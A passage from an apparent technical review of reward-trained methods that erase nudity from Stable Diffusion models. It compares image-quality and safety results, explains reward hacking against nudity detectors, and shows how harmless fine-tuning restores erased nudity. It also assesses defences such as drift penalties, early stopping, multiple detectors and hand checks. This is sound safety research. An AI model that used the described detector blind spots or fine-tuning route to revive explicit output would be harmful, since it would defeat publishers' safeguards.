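| Frozen generator with controller | 41% to 21% unsafe pictures | 14.43 | 15.76 | 33 | 30 |

FID tends to be higher when researchers calculate it from fewer pictures, so the baselines again differ between papers. Han and Li used 6,000 captions, and Kumar and colleagues used about 3,000. The relative increases are easier to compare. FID rose by 26% for ShieldDiff, 36% for ForceForget, and 40% and 30% for the two versions of SafeDiffusion-R1. The controller raised it by only 9%, but also left about half of the unsafe pictures.

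CLIP scores fell much less, so the trained generators still mostly draw what harmless prompts describe. The rise in FID doesn't show whether people would like the new pictures less. ShieldDiff's pictures scored higher than the original generator's on an automatic measure of beauty (4.92 against 4.68), even though their FID was worse. But Han and Li show some visibly degraded pictures from harmless prompts, and note that reinforcement learning can push a generator towards a cartoon-like style.

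CGRU's effect on image quality is the least certain. Vysotskyi and colleagues report no FID for the nudity experiment, and they attribute the lower CLIP score partly to suggestive wording in the prompts. But they write in their appendix that they calculated CLIP scores on 30,000 prompts from MJHQ, a general image-quality collection. If that applies to the nudity experiment, the drop of about one point occurred on ordinary prompts and is not a side effect of suppressing nudity.

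Supervised methods can do less damage to image quality. In the ForceForget paper, RECE had an FID of 22.12 and almost the same CLIP score as ForceForget, but it had 19 explicit detections to ForceForget's ten. A developer who cares most about image quality could reasonably choose RECE, although it was less resistant to attack prompts. EraseDiff, by contrast, resisted the attack in CGRU's test best, but Kumar and colleagues measured its FID at 307.70, so it had largely stopped making usable pictures.

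ForceForget's training also works on other versions of Stable Diffusion, though its side effects differ. When Han and Li loaded the weights trained on version 1.4 into version 1.5, NRR on I2P's sexual prompts rose from 78.3% to 99.2%. They trained SDXL separately, and its NRR on I2P rose from 94.63% to 99.03%. SDXL gained less because it produced less nudity before training, yet its CLIP score fell by 1.56 points, about twice as much as on version 1.4.

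*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) criticises tests that check only whether a concept is gone and image quality is preserved. It compares erasure methods on six criteria, including side effects on related concepts, prompts in other languages and resistance to attacks. No method did best on all six. The studies of reward-trained systems cover some of these criteria, but none reports how the generator responds to I2P-style prompts in other languages.

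### Starting from an existing picture

Stable Diffusion can also edit a user's picture by adding noise to it and then removing the noise while following a prompt. At a strength of 0.5, it runs about half of the usual denoising steps, so much of the original picture remains. Editing is a hard test for a safety method because nudity can come from the input picture as well as from the prompt.

Han and Li generated 800 nude pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used each as the starting point for five new ones, with the prompt "a photo of a naked person". ForceForget's NRR was 96.4%. The five other methods they tested scored below 30%: 28.6% for RECE, 18.8% for SafeGen, 12.4% for ESD, 9.75% for Co-Erasing and 8.4% for MACE. About 144 of ForceForget's 4,000 pictures still contained nudity.

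This is ForceForget's clearest lead over other methods, and far too large to be chance or a few detector errors. But it probably isn't a general benefit of training with a reward. ShieldDiff was also trained with a reward, and Han and colleagues tested it in much the same way, using a score that adds up NudeNet's detections in each picture. It did only modestly better than other methods, averaging 1.29 compared with 1.46 for SafeGen and 1.56 for ESD.

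The difference may come from ForceForget's extra layer or from its alignment reward, which favours pictures of a clothed person. The prompt may have helped too, because "naked" is one of ForceForget's four training words. Repeating the test with prompts that contain none of those words would show how much the result depends on them.

Turning a picture of a clothed person into a nude one is the more worrying use, because it threatens the privacy of real people. In the test of this use, ForceForget reached 100%, while the other methods ranged from 59.2% to 93.8%. All 500 pictures in that test came from a single starting image, so the result may not hold for other people, poses or clothes. Han and Li also don't measure how much of the input picture is preserved in either test, so a generator that replaced the person with a dressed stranger would get a perfect score.

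## Pleasing the detector without removing the content

Training with a safety reward favours any change that raises the detector's score. Removing nudity raises it, but so does a change that makes the detector misclassify the picture, and the training program can't distinguish them. The second kind of change is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

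Under the strict definition in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a reward is hackable if a generator can earn the highest possible reward and still be worse than the original generator by the true standard. A nudity detector with a serious blind spot meets this definition, because a generator that drew only nudes the detector misses would get a perfect score. But the definition only requires that such a generator be possible, and a real training run may never produce one.

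The generator's pictures might still be explicit but score as safe, or they might be safe but badly drawn. The generator might also stop producing nudity but keep the ability to draw it. That last outcome isn't strictly reward hacking, because the reward never measured ability, but it matters just as much to a publisher who wants the content gone.

### Explicit pictures that score as safe

Vysotskyi and colleagues warn that a generator trained with a poor detector could learn to fool it without removing the concept. They don't report this happening in CGRU, and the large fall in NudeNet's counts makes widespread fooling unlikely.

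Experiments with other rewards give better evidence that reinforcement learning can find such errors. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator started writing the number into the picture. One result had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing apparently influenced LLaVA's description of the count, so the picture earned a high reward with the wrong number of turtles. The training program had no access to LLaVA's internals, so hiding a detector's internals doesn't prevent this.

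Short training runs offer some protection, because training can only reinforce detector errors that occur in the scored pictures. When Black and colleagues trained on a model of human preferences, clear over-optimisation began within 25,000 scored pictures for one of four prompts. In ForceForget's run of roughly 1,920 pictures, a detector that missed one nude in 100 would miss at most about 19. Those misses could shift the generator slightly, but they would give training much less to reinforce than Black and colleagues' runs did.

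### Why a differentiable detector may be easier to exploit

DRaFT follows the detector's gradient, which covers every pixel. A 512 by 512 colour picture contains 786,432 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares this to adversarial attacks, in which tiny calculated changes make a classifier give the wrong answer. DDPO and GRPO learn only from the scores of randomly varied pictures, so they would find such changes only by chance. They should be more likely to find visible tricks like the writing above the turtles.

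Kim and Sim measure how fragile a high score is by its sharpness,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta)\right],$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for picture $x$, $\delta$ is a small change to the picture, and $\rho$ limits its size. If a picture scores 0.95 but an almost identical one scores 0.30, the sharpness there is at least 0.65. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of DRaFT, using a model of human preferences as the reward. When sharpness was higher, two other preference models tended to give the pictures lower scores (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Many things change together during training, so these correlations don't prove that sharpness caused the decline.

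Kim and Sim's remedy is to train on the lowest reward among nearly identical pictures, so a gain that disappears after a tiny change no longer counts. They also apply small changes to the generator's weights. Neither step requires retraining the reward model. They developed this approach for preference models, but it should also work with a differentiable nudity detector. It wouldn't help with a nude that the detector consistently misses, because the nearly identical pictures would also score as safe.

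### Safe pictures that look worse

A safety reward doesn't measure image quality, so a distorted picture of a dressed person can score as well as a good one. Black and colleagues observed an extreme version of this when they rewarded pictures for staying large after JPEG compression. The generator eventually produced only noise, which is hard to compress.

Hong, Kao and colleagues studied less extreme damage in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Janus-Pro, which builds pictures from tokens instead of removing noise, with four different rewards: a model of human preferences, the object detector Grounding DINO, a language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and the preference model and detector combined. All four led to distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged figures.

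To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one picture free of such faults and the other faulty. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46, and scored the faulty one higher in 13. This is relevant to NudeNet, which also looks for items on a fixed list and draws boxes around them. A detector of this kind can recognise each arm without detecting that the person has three.

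Despite the damage, Janus-Pro's realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.355 to 0.410 after training with Grounding DINO, and it rose with the other rewards too. Because the faults appeared alongside real improvements, an average score could hide them.

Han and Li show a few degraded ForceForget pictures, which are the direct evidence of this problem in generators trained against nudity. Han and Li don't count the failures, so the pictures prove that the problem exists but not that it is common.

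The cartoon-like style that Han and Li mention appeared in nearly all of Black and colleagues' pictures after training on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may show animals doing human activities mostly as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The explanation about animals doesn't fit ForceForget's four prompts, but its alignment reward uses a captioning model that might also recognise cartoons more easily. The safety reward could also contribute, because it leaves out any classes for drawings. Han and Li have already trained generators with each reward alone, so counting the cartoons each generator draws from harmless captions would help identify the cause.

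*Explore or Converge?* (2026) offers a more general explanation, which is that repetitive structures and loss of variety come from using the same final reward for every denoising step. If that is right, CGRU's critic might help, though it would also learn the detector's mistakes.

### Nudity the generator can still draw

Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that CGRU may "re-route generation pathways rather than fully erase" a concept. In their pictures, another object or a person often replaces the erased object. This looks better than noise would, but it doesn't show whether the generator could still draw the original object. Attack prompts still occasionally worked against CGRU, which suggests that some ability to draw nudity remains, while Han and Lee's generator is frozen and keeps all of that ability by design.

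The strongest evidence comes from other erasure methods. Kim and colleagues took generators with nudity already erased and fine-tuned them on harmless anime-style pictures, as a hobbyist might to get a new style. They used three datasets, which they checked by hand for exposed body parts. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, before and after fine-tuning.

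| Generator | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no erasure | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, with LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, with LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| ESD, safety LoRA detached during fine-tuning | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, safety LoRA detached during fine-tuning | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD, and SDD is based on self-distillation. Nudity returned most strongly after fine-tuning on the Danbooru pictures, which Kim and colleagues chose because they are close to the border between safe and unsafe. It returned before the generator had learned the anime style. Kim and colleagues report the same problem with MACE, and when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

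The fine-tuning seems to partly undo the safety training. With a safety LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, and a later LoRA for the new style, $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$, the weights are

$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}.$$

If $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ contains part of the reverse of $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, it cancels some of the safety change. Kim and colleagues tested this by subtracting $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ from the original generator, which made nudity less common. They also trained a LoRA on five pictures of sneakers with the safety LoRA present, then attached the sneaker LoRA to the original generator. The sneaker LoRA had apparently learned to add nudity, because 62% of the resulting images were harmful, compared with 32% when it was trained without the safety LoRA.

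The proposed remedy is to detach the safety LoRA, train the new style on the original generator, and then attach both. This works well in the table, and a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could do it for every customer. It is harder with downloadable models, because users can't detach a safety LoRA that the publisher has merged into the weights.

None of the erasure methods in that study trains on a detector's scores. ForceForget, CGRU and SafeDiffusion-R1 use LoRA, so they could have the same weakness, but this is an inference. Reward training might leave more or less of the original ability than ESD does.

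### Penalising drift from the original generator

A common defence against reward hacking is to penalise the generator for moving away from the original. Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, a method from 2023, train a generator to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c) - \kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\right],$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original generator and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both generators draw each step from a bell curve of the same width, so each KL term is the squared distance between their best estimates, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Unlike SafeDiffusion-R1's penalty, this one limits drift over the whole run.

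Fan and colleagues found that without the penalty, pictures could have over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is weak evidence because they tested the penalty's effect on only one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Black and colleagues used no such penalty and got higher rewards than DPOK on all four of DPOK's prompts. Their pictures were still good after 20,000 scores, so a short run may not need a penalty.

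He and colleagues give a formula for the best possible generator under this kind of penalty:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{orig}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\kappa}\right).$$

Suppose that for some explicit prompt, 90% of the original generator's pictures are nudes that the detector recognises, 2% are nudes that it misses, and 8% show dressed people. The safety rewards are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.90. With these invented numbers, the formula gives:

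| Penalty strength κ | Recognised nudes | Missed nudes | Dressed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 79.2% | 4.3% | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 29.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

A strong penalty leaves most of the nudity in place. If the penalty is very weak, a difference of 0.05 in the detector's scores almost entirely determines which pictures the model makes, and nearly every picture becomes a nude that the detector misses. With a penalty of either 0.1 or 0.01, the detector would report almost no nudity. These results assume unlimited training, so a real run should be less extreme.

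Even at 0.1, missed nudes rise from 2% to 29%. The penalty can't distinguish them from pictures of dressed people, because the detector scores both as safe. It also discourages every change to the generator, including the removal of nudity. A developer could apply the penalty only to harmless prompts, where the original pictures are worth preserving, but ForceForget's training would first need harmless prompts.

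He and colleagues instead penalise only the pictures with the most suspicious rewards. They rank each batch by the training reward and by two other reward models. In a batch of 32, a picture that beats 30 others on the training reward but an average of only 10 on the other models gets a suspicion score of 30/32 − 10/32, or about 0.63. They report that penalising about 10% of pictures was enough to prevent reward hacking. For nudity, the comparison models would have to be other nudity detectors. He and colleagues also replace the original generator with a more recent copy from time to time, which speeds up learning but removes the fixed limit on total drift.

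### Stopping early

Black and colleagues dealt with over-optimisation by looking for the last saved version of each generator before its pictures got worse. They also cite research suggesting that a drift penalty may do little more than early stopping. Early stopping is simpler, but the developer needs a signal other than the reward to decide when to stop, because the reward may keep rising as the pictures get worse.

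A held-out detector, one that isn't used in the reward, can reveal over-optimisation. Black and colleagues noticed it within 25,000 pictures because the score from a separate beauty model fell. With a safety reward, a developer could stop training when the held-out detector starts finding more nudity while the training detector's scores are still improving. The final test should then use a third detector, because the developer has already used the held-out one to choose the final generator.

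### Using several detectors

Vysotskyi and colleagues suggest combining several rewards to make them harder to fool. In the invented example above, suppose two more detectors give the missed nudes safety rewards of 0.20 and 0.10. The average reward for those pictures falls from 0.95 to 0.42. If the averages for the other pictures stay the same, the share of missed nudes at a penalty strength of 0.1 drops from 29% to 0.2%. If all three detectors make the same mistake, the share stays at 29%.

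The detectors should therefore differ in design and training data, as in testing. Combining rewards has limits. When Hong and colleagues trained on both the preference model and Grounding DINO, improvements were steadier than with either alone, but the distorted objects remained because neither model reliably penalised them. *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking as unresolved in diffusion models trained with reinforcement learning.

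### Checking by hand

People can find mistakes that all the detectors share, and their labels can improve the reward. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model that checks for visual faults. The model scored the clean picture higher in 161 of 202 pairs. Adding its score to the Grounding DINO reward raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.410 to 0.555.

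A similar check for nudity could use a few hundred pictures saved during training. Reviewers should include pictures on which the detectors disagree and pictures with very high safety rewards, because training makes the high-reward ones more common. They would need to repeat the check as the generator changes, since new mistakes may appear.

Looking at the generator's pictures can't reveal an ability it isn't currently using. A developer could test for such an ability by fine-tuning a copy of the generator on harmless pictures, as Kim and colleagues did, and measuring how much nudity returns.
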